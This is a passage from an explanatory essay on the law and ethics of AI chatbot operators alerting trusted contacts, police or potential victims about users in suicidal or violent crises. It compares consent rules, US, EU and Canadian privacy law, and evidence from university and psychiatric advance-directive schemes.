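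- *Emergency.* The company may disclose the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

The emergency exception for contents doesn't cover disclosures to private individuals. The law defines contents as any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so OpenAI's short notice that a user has discussed suicide would count as contents, even without the conversation itself.

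If the Act applies, OpenAI could tell the police about Ana without her consent, but it could tell her brother only if she had agreed. She gives that agreement when she names him as her trusted contact.

In Carl's case, OpenAI could report him to the police, but it couldn't warn his former partner without his consent. An operator that warned both, as California encourages therapists to do, might break federal law. To comply with the Act, it would have to rely on the police to warn the partner.

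The Act is a doubtful fit for an AI assistant, however. Congress had in mind services such as email, where a company carries messages between two people, but Ana writes to OpenAI's own system. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, it can consent to the disclosure itself, so the Act hardly restricts it.

The Act also covers companies that store or process data for the public, but it protects the contents only if the company isn't authorised to access them for other purposes. OpenAI reads some conversations for safety, so it could argue that this part doesn't apply either. No court appears to have settled the question for chatbots. A cautious operator will get the user's consent before alerting a friend and send emergency reports only to the authorities.

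California's SB 1119 allows for this uncertainty by not requiring operators to do anything that violates federal law. A teenager who agreed to link accounts, knowing that a parent might hear about a crisis, has arguably consented to the notice. But the duty to notify parents after serious self-harm also covers teenagers who never linked an account, and without their consent the notice could conflict with the Act.

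State privacy laws can be stricter. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects health information held by companies outside the medical system. Hanson points out that this includes algorithmic inferences about someone's mental state. If a classifier flags Ana as suicidal, that result is therefore protected even if she never mentioned a diagnosis. A company generally needs her consent to collect such information and a separate consent to share it, unless the collection or sharing is necessary for a service she has requested.

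The Washington law makes an exception for preventing and reporting illegal activity, which should cover Carl's threat. Suicide isn't a crime, and the law doesn't appear to have a general exception for emergencies. So even calling the police about Ana without her consent could be risky there.

Washington has also passed a chatbot law, effective in January 2027, that requires operators to respond to signs of self-harm. Operators must detect those signs to respond to them, so a court would probably accept the detection. It would have less reason to accept an alert to Ana's brother, because the chatbot law doesn't require one.

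### Europe and Canada

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for any use of personal data. One such ground is protecting someone's "vital interests", which covers the life of the user or of another person. But information about Ana's suicidal thoughts is health data, which needs a further exemption. The exemption for vital interests applies only if she is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

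The usual example is an unconscious patient, but Ana is awake and writing in full sentences. A lawyer could argue that a severe crisis has taken away her capacity to decide, but an employee reading her messages can hardly establish this. Her explicit consent, given in advance, is a much safer basis for contacting her brother. Scanning chats for suicidal users also uses health data, so the operator needs an exemption for the scanning itself.

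Carl's threat may reveal nothing about his health, in which case the operator doesn't need the further exemption. Under the GDPR's preamble, reporting possible crimes to the authorities is a legitimate interest, and protecting the former partner's life could justify warning the partner directly.

The EU has something close to a duty to warn. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Lawyers can disagree about whether a company that stores users' chats with its own assistant is a hosting service. If it is, then in the EU OpenAI would have to report Carl, whatever its own policy. Ana isn't planning a crime, so the duty wouldn't cover her.

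Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information to the police, a friend or anyone else who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay.

| Without the user's consent, may the operator tell ... | The police about Ana? | Ana's brother? | Carl's former partner? |
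|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, if it applies | Yes, in an emergency | No | No |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| GDPR | Only if she can't consent | Only if she can't consent | Probably, if no health data is involved |
| PIPEDA (Canada) | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency |

If Ana lived in Toronto, OpenAI could therefore tell her brother even if she had never named him. It would first have to find out that she has a brother, how to reach him and whether she is safe with him. It might know none of this unless she had told ChatGPT.

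## What consent should an alert require?

What the law permits doesn't settle what an operator ought to do. An operator has five rules to choose from:

1. No alerts: the operator never tells anyone about a user who is in danger.
2. Opt-in: the operator sends alerts only about users who have found the feature and set it up, as ChatGPT does for adults.
3. Required choice: everyone who signs up must say whether they want a trusted contact, and may say no.
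4. On unless switched off: alerts are active for everyone who hasn't turned them off.
5. Emergency alerts without consent: the operator may alert someone when a user's life seems to be in immediate danger, whatever the user has said.

An operator can combine these rules, as some universities do. The University of Bristol's *Student's Trusted person* requires every student to name someone. Each year the university asks students for permission to tell that person about serious concerns. Students can refuse, but the university may override a refusal if it thinks a student's "vital interests" are at stake, for example in a mental health crisis.

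### No alerts, or only for those who sign up

If operators never sent alerts, people could confide in an assistant without wondering who would hear about it. But a woman who knows from an earlier crisis that she won't call for help couldn't have the operator alert her brother, even if she wanted that.

Opt-in lets a user who wants the alert have it without imposing it on anyone else. The operator discloses nothing without the user's permission, and the message goes to someone the user picked. The main difficulty is that the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to enrol. A better sign-up screen can reach those who didn't know about the feature or kept putting it off, but it won't do much for those who decline out of shame.

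Information alone may not achieve much either. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 French patients with severe mental illness who had recently been in hospital against their will. Everyone learned about advance directives, which are instructions a person gives while well about how to be treated in a later crisis. Half were also offered help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. In that half, 55% completed a directive, compared with 7% in the other half. Naming a trusted contact in an app is much easier than writing a treatment plan, but the patients had a much more obvious reason to plan ahead than most ChatGPT users.

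### Asking everyone

Requiring users to choose whether to allow alerts reaches people who would never have looked for the feature. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) examined the records of about 30,000 students a year at a British university that asks for permission at registration. In 2020, 91% of students agreed that the university could notify an emergency contact if it had serious concerns about their mental health, as did 90% in 2021.

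Students with probable depression were less likely to agree (odds ratio 0.63). So were students whose gender identity differed from their sex, those who were lesbian, gay or bisexual, and those with a disability. If 92% of students without probable depression agreed, an odds ratio of 0.63 means about 88% of those with it did, a gap of only about four percentage points.

Suppose that 1,000 users of an assistant will become suicidal next year. If 5% of other users opt in and the same odds ratio applies, about 32 of the 1,000 will have a trusted contact. If everyone had to choose, and agreed at the university's rates, about 880 would have one. An AI company would probably get far fewer people to agree, because students expect a university to look after them. But even if only 40% of the 1,000 agreed, about twelve times as many would have a contact as under opt-in.

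People can forget that they consented. According to the higher education site Wonkhe, 93% of Bristol's students gave permission in 2018. Linton, Biddle and colleagues surveyed students there the following May for *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts* (2022). Only 25% of the 2,637 who responded recalled agreeing, and 54% weren't sure what they had chosen. Many had presumably ticked a box on a long form and forgotten about it. A user who has forgotten that she agreed may feel just as betrayed by an alert as one who never agreed. Asking again each year, as Bristol does, should help, and an operator could also send an occasional reminder.

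Linton and colleagues asked the students who remembered refusing why they had refused. The most common reason was not wanting the contact to worry, followed by preferring to tell the contact themselves. But one student wrote that their family was abusive, and another said their parents had threatened to take them out of university if they didn't seem happy enough. A third had named their scholarship provider as their contact and feared losing the scholarship. An operator that pressed these users to change their minds could do them serious harm.

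A required choice also doesn't work for people who have nobody to name, so the form needs an option for them, such as "I have no one, but I'd accept a call from a counsellor", if the operator can arrange such calls.

Illinois's *Student Optional Disclosure of Private Mental Health Act* already requires colleges to give each new student a form on which to authorise or refuse disclosure to a person of their choice. A physician, psychologist or other qualified examiner must first find that the student poses a clear danger, and then has at most 24 hours to try to reach that person. An operator could easily copy the form, but the examination would be harder to copy because an OpenAI reviewer reads messages without meeting the user.

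Even when users have agreed to alerts, an operator may send very few. In the first year of its scheme, the University of Bristol contacted the parents of 36 students, according to HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides*. That is about one student in 750.

### Switching alerts on by default

Defaults can change what hospital patients accept. Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2018), in *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing*, randomly varied how staff in an American emergency department offered an HIV test to 8,715 patients. Acceptance was 44% when staff said that patients could let someone know if they wanted a test, 55% when staff asked, "Would you like a test today?", and 68% when staff said, "You will be tested unless you decline". Some patients in each group were also offered up to $10. A meta-analysis, *HIV Testing Uptake According to Opt-In, Opt-Out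 or Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, also found higher uptake with opt-out testing.

The hospital patients all heard at least a weak offer, but many ChatGPT users have never seen any mention of Trusted Contact. Asking them could therefore make a bigger difference than it did in the hospital.

But a default only works if the rest of the process works too. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction with Emergency Department Opt-In and Opt-Out* describes an emergency department where switching to opt-out raised the share of patients offered a test from 28% to 76%. But the share of them who accepted fell from 63% to 31%, and a quarter of those who accepted never completed the test. Staff tested 17.4% of eligible patients before the switch and 17.5% after it.

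Even if OpenAI switched the feature on for everyone, it would have nobody to alert about most of its users, because they haven't named a contact. It might take a name from the emergency contacts on Ana's phone, but she may have chosen that person in case of a car crash. The University of York's *Trusted contact* keeps emergency contacts and trusted contacts separate for this reason. Students must name an emergency contact, whom the university usually calls only when it can't ask for consent, but they can decide whether to have a trusted contact.

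Consent rates estimated from the HIV results may also be too high for the people most at risk. In Montoy and colleagues' trial, high-risk patients accepted the test more often than low-risk patients, whereas depressed students agreed to alerts less often than other students.

Turning alerts on by default is easiest to justify for people who would have agreed but never got round to it, and hardest for people who don't notice the setting, especially if the operator lists a dangerous partner as their contact. Failing to opt out also isn't the explicit consent that European law requires for health data. Requiring users to choose yes or no avoids both problems and probably keeps much of the benefit of a default.

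### Alerting without consent

Some people in danger won't have agreed to anything, and an emergency exception is the only one of the five rules that covers them. Even people who refuse at sign-up may not mean it for every situation. Linton and colleagues found that several students who had refused permission would still understand a call to their family if they were suicidal.

The University of Sussex's *Sharing Information with Trusted Contacts Procedure* requires students to name a contact but doesn't ask in advance for permission to share information with that person. In a crisis, senior staff try to get the student's consent. If they can't, they may share information anyway, after considering whether the student is estranged from the contact or has reported abuse. They then make every effort to tell the student. Sussex believes it involves contacts about as often as universities that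 ask for permission in advance, but it gives no figures.

An AI company would find this much harder. Sussex can bring together people from the student's residence, department and counselling service, and someone can knock on the student's door. OpenAI's reviewers may know only what Ana has typed.

The exception also weakens every promise the operator makes. If ChatGPT tells Ana that nobody will hear about her unless she agrees, and her brother then gets a message, other users will reasonably doubt the promise, and those who would confide only on that condition may stop. But if the operator waits until a crisis to ask for consent, some people will have stopped answering. A bereaved father quoted by Banbury FM argued that consent at registration allows a university to seek help for a student who "won't present themselves". That is a good reason for assistants to ask early too.

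### When Ana changes her mind

Suppose Ana names her brother as her trusted contact in March, when she is well. One night in October, she tells ChatGPT that she will end her life. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her brother, and she removes him in the settings. Should ChatGPT follow her decision from March or the one from October?

Psychiatrists and philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name "Ulysses contracts". In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death. In the psychiatric version, called a self-binding directive, a person asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse treatment at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

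*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a 48-year-old man, P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. When he is well, he asks doctors to admit him early next time, even if he still seems to be in control. The warning signs he lists include fast speech, irritability, going travelling and "bible-bashing". Doctors have usually waited until he got much worse, because at first he didn't meet the threshold for compulsory treatment.

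P's request relies on what philosophers call precedent autonomy, the principle that what a person wants while able to make decisions takes priority over what they want after losing that ability. If P showed the warning signs on his list and refused treatment, Gergel and Owen would have doctors assess whether he could still make decisions about his care, using the list as evidence. Doctors could treat him against his will only if he couldn't; otherwise, he would be free to revoke the directive.

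*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of people with bipolar disorder, in which 77% of 932 respondents thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. Most of those who explained their support said that illness distorted their thinking. Some respondents disagreed strongly, including one who wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and defended the right to make bad decisions. Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, and those interested in advance planning were probably more likely to do so.

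P had been through many episodes and knew what he was like in them, while this may be Ana's first crisis. Nobody at OpenAI can examine Ana the way a doctor can examine P. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, people very often lose the capacity to make treatment decisions during mania, and can lose it in severe depression, so Ana may still have that capacity. *Consent in flux*, an ethics paper on brain implants, argues that an earlier statement generally shouldn't bind a competent person who has since changed her mind. On that view, Ana's October decision counts unless someone has shown that she lacks the capacity to make it.

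On the other hand, P is asking for weeks of compulsory treatment, whereas Ana's brother would only get a message. If the operator wrongly follows her March decision, she loses some privacy and may be furious, but if it wrongly follows her October decision, she may die. The operator can therefore reasonably send an alert with less certainty about her state of mind than a doctor would need to detain her, provided she knew in March that she was giving up the power to cancel immediately.

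Evidence from ordinary advance directives is encouraging. In Tinland and colleagues' trial, 27% of the patients offered a peer worker had a compulsory admission in the following year, compared with 40% of the others. However, only 29 of the 196 patients offered a peer worker used their directive in a crisis, so talking to the peer worker may have helped as much as the document. The trial also didn't address whether doctors should follow a directive that the patient has come to reject.

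### A waiting period, and the contact who turns violent

An operator could offer Ana a compromise in March under which removing her brother would take effect after 48 hours. Reviewers could still alert him during that time if they thought she was in serious danger. Nobody would have to decide whether she was competent, and he would be removed after two days if she still wanted that. The delay would barely affect her if she removed him on an ordinary day, since the operator would have no reason to write to him.

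Now suppose her contact is her boyfriend. He hits her on Sunday, and she removes him that evening. On Monday she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die. Because of the waiting period, he still gets the alert she had tried to prevent. He may even have told her in March to agree to the delay. Undue influence is also a worry with psychiatric directives. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, found that patients, relatives and professionals in three countries raised it, and suggested involving a neutral person, such as a peer worker, when someone writes a directive.

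The obvious fix is a button labeled "I don't feel safe with this person". It would remove the contact immediately, without asking for proof or sending the notice that removed contacts now get from OpenAI.

Ana could press the same button in October to block an alert to a kind brother. The operator can't tell whether she is telling the truth, but it should believe her because wrongly disbelieving her is the worse mistake. It may send her attacker a message about her suicidal thoughts. If she is lying, the operator loses the alert but can still urge her to call someone and refer her to a crisis line. The waiting period would still help anyone who removes a contact on impulse but is unwilling to accuse that person falsely.

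A second contact would make the dilemma less severe. If Ana had also named a friend, she could remove her boyfriend immediately and the friend would still receive alerts.

The safeguards mustn't be so burdensome that nobody uses the option. Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but Gergel and Owen reported extremely low take-up, which they blamed on complicated legal requirements. Scholten and colleagues add that getting legal authorisation to use a directive can take more than four weeks.

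### The argument about paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. An alert that Ana has asked for and still wants isn't paternalistic. Nor is a report to the police about Carl, because its purpose is to protect his former partner. An alert that Ana refuses is paternalistic, and the argument for sending it goes like this:

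1. Ana is likely enough to die or come to serious harm tonight.
2. An alert would make this less likely, and the benefit would outweigh the harm the alert could do.
3. Nothing less intrusive would work as well.
4. Her refusal is impaired, because the crisis has taken away her ability to weigh the decision.
5. It is permissible to interfere with an impaired choice to prevent serious harm.
6. Therefore, the operator may alert her brother.

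The first two premises are uncertain for any individual user. Most people who write about suicide don't attempt it, and no published study has tested whether such an alert helps. Whether something less intrusive would work depends on what the assistant has already tried. If it hasn't asked Ana to ring her brother herself, the operator can't reasonably claim to have tried every less intrusive option.

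The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. An operator needs evidence beyond a wish to die that the user is incapable of deciding, such as confusion, intoxication, delusions or a sudden reversal of what she has wanted for months. If the wish alone were enough, the premise would be true of every suicidal person, and none could ever validly refuse an alert. Even with the additional evidence, a reviewer who only reads the user's messages may get it wrong.

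Most people accept the fifth premise in some form. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back. Soft paternalists would let the bystander do this only to find out whether the man knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go.

An alert is harder to undo than stopping the man at the bridge. The bystander can let him go after a minute, leaving him as free as before, but Ana's brother can't forget what he has read if she turns out to have been thinking clearly. A phone call to Ana from a trained counsellor would be closer to the bridge example, because the counsellor could find out what she understands before anyone in her family hears.

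If Ana's refusal is competent, the argument works only if an operator may override a competent adult's choice for her own good, which is a much stronger premise. Hard paternalists think this is sometimes permissible, and can point out that death would prevent all her later choices. Followers of Kant typically reject the premise because they think taking the decision away from a competent adult, however bad her decision is, fails to respect her as someone who can run her own life.

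On this view, a competent adult may refuse all alerts, even in an emergency, without giving a reason. She may have a sister who would never stop calling, or have thought about her illness for years and want one place where she can talk about death without consequences. She can be very sad and still competent, and telling a company a secret doesn't give it the right to decide who else should know. The operator could still disagree with her, offer a hotline and keep urging her to talk to someone.

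A contractualist reply is that we all know we could become depressed, so we would all agree in advance to a short intervention to find out whether we had. This is a good argument for people who have never been asked. It is much weaker if an operator asked Ana while she was well and she said no, because her answer is no longer hypothetical. If she first refuses at two in the morning, her refusal is weaker evidence of what she wants in general. A required choice therefore helps an operator distinguish a settled refusal from one made in a crisis, in addition to raising enrolment.

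### What else should the agreement settle?

Ana's brother should have to agree as well. Bristol only says that a trusted person should know about the role, and Sussex leaves it to students to ask. OpenAI is stricter and requires him to accept first. This covers fewer users, but a brother who has never heard of the arrangement may take the alert for a scam. OpenAI also tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. The invitation should state what he may be asked to do and at what hours, so that he can decline before anyone depends on him.

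Ana should still get a warning before the message goes out, as she does now. The University of Wolverhampton promises in *Helping Us Support You During Serious Difficulties* to speak to the student first in almost all situations. Ana should also be able to object, but the agreement has to state what effect an objection can have. She might correct a fact ("this is a scene from my novel"), suggest someone else ("tell my friend, not him") or just say no. A reviewer should always consider a correction and can usually follow a suggestion. Whether a plain no stops the alert should depend on what she chose in March. If the danger seems immediate, she may have only a few minutes to reply.

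OpenAI currently decides what the message says, and it is the same for everyone. Ana could instead choose between "please check on Ana today" and a message that mentions suicide. The first protects her privacy better, but her brother may put off calling until the evening. If she also lets the operator tell him whether she has described a plan, he can better judge how fast to act. She should see the exact wording before she agrees.

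Ben needs different triggers, because he may never mention suicide. Suppose he has had a manic episode before. After recovering, he could list his own signs, as P did: less than five hours' sleep for three nights, talk of a mission, plans to quit his job. He could then ask the operator to tell his sister if two of them appear in the same week.

Personal signs can be misleading. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, which many healthy people do in December. A misleading sign is much less of a problem when the only consequence is a call from Ben's sister. The alert may still strain their relationship, because someone in a manic state can become suspicious of the person trying to help. The operator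 would also have to track Ben's sleep and plans over several weeks, which should require his separate permission.

Finally, the agreement should expire unless the user renews it, because alerting an outdated contact could harm the user.

### Teenagers

Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult must justify it, but that with a child, anyone who objects to the interference must justify the objection. This supports alerting the parents of a 13-year-old even if she would rather they didn't know. The argument is weaker for a 17-year-old, who may be able to vote and sign up for Trusted Contact within months. According to Scholten and colleagues, Dutch law lets people write a self-binding directive from the age of 16 if they have the capacity. If a 16-year-old can plan her own compulsory treatment, she can probably help decide who is told about a crisis.

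A teenager's consent is also hard to interpret. When a father asks his daughter to link her account to his, she may agree because she has no real choice. Asking for her agreement is still useful because it lets her know that he may be alerted about her, but an operator should not treat her agreement as proof that she wants him to be.

A parent is the right person to tell for most teenagers, but a 15-year-old whose father beats her needs a way to name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without him finding out. The teenagers in the Youth-Nominated Support Team trials also chose their own adults.

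Some teenagers will falsely claim to be unsafe at home so that their parents don't find out. An operator can guard against this by still sending the alert, but to someone other than the parents. The girl's aunt would be alerted instead of her father. If she had named nobody else, reviewers could contact a child protection agency or connect her directly with a trained counsellor. Lying would then gain a teenager little, and nobody would have to prove that they are unsafe at home.

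Exposure can also be a danger at home. A transgender boy whose parents don't know may fear that an alert will lead them to search his phone, even though the message reveals nothing about his gender. In the British university's records, transgender, lesbian, gay and bisexual students agreed to alerts less often than other students. The study doesn't show why, but fear of exposure at home is a plausible reason. These students were old enough to refuse, but a 14-year-old with linked accounts may not be able to. The operator should therefore ask him in private whether it is safe to contact his parents, and ask again before sending an alert if there is time.

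### The rules applied to Ana and Ben

| Rule | Ana, who writes that she will end her life tonight | Ben, who grows manic over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | Her brother hears only if she tells him | His sister hears only if she notices herself |
| Opt-in | Her brother hears if she found the feature in time and hasn't removed him | His sister hears if he enrolled and the feature covers mania |
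| Required choice | The operator has her answer from when she was well, which may be no | The same, but he must also have agreed to triggers for mania |
| On unless switched off | Nobody hears unless the operator has a name | The same, and standard triggers may miss him |
| Emergency alerts without consent | Her brother or the police may hear, if the operator can find them | Probably nobody hears, because no single day looks like an emergency |

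The most intrusive rule does the most for Ana but almost nothing for Ben, because he may have spent his savings and left his job by the time he is in obvious danger. He has more to gain than she does from deciding in advance, and a better case for binding himself. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted to hospital with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Those patients were probably more ill than Ben is in his third week, but he is heading in the same direction, and he is likely to remove his sister as a trusted contact because he feels wonderful.

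If this is his first episode, though, none of the five rules is likely to help much. He doesn't know his own warning signs yet, and when ChatGPT asked him at sign-up whether he wanted alerts about mania, he probably thought the question didn't apply to him.
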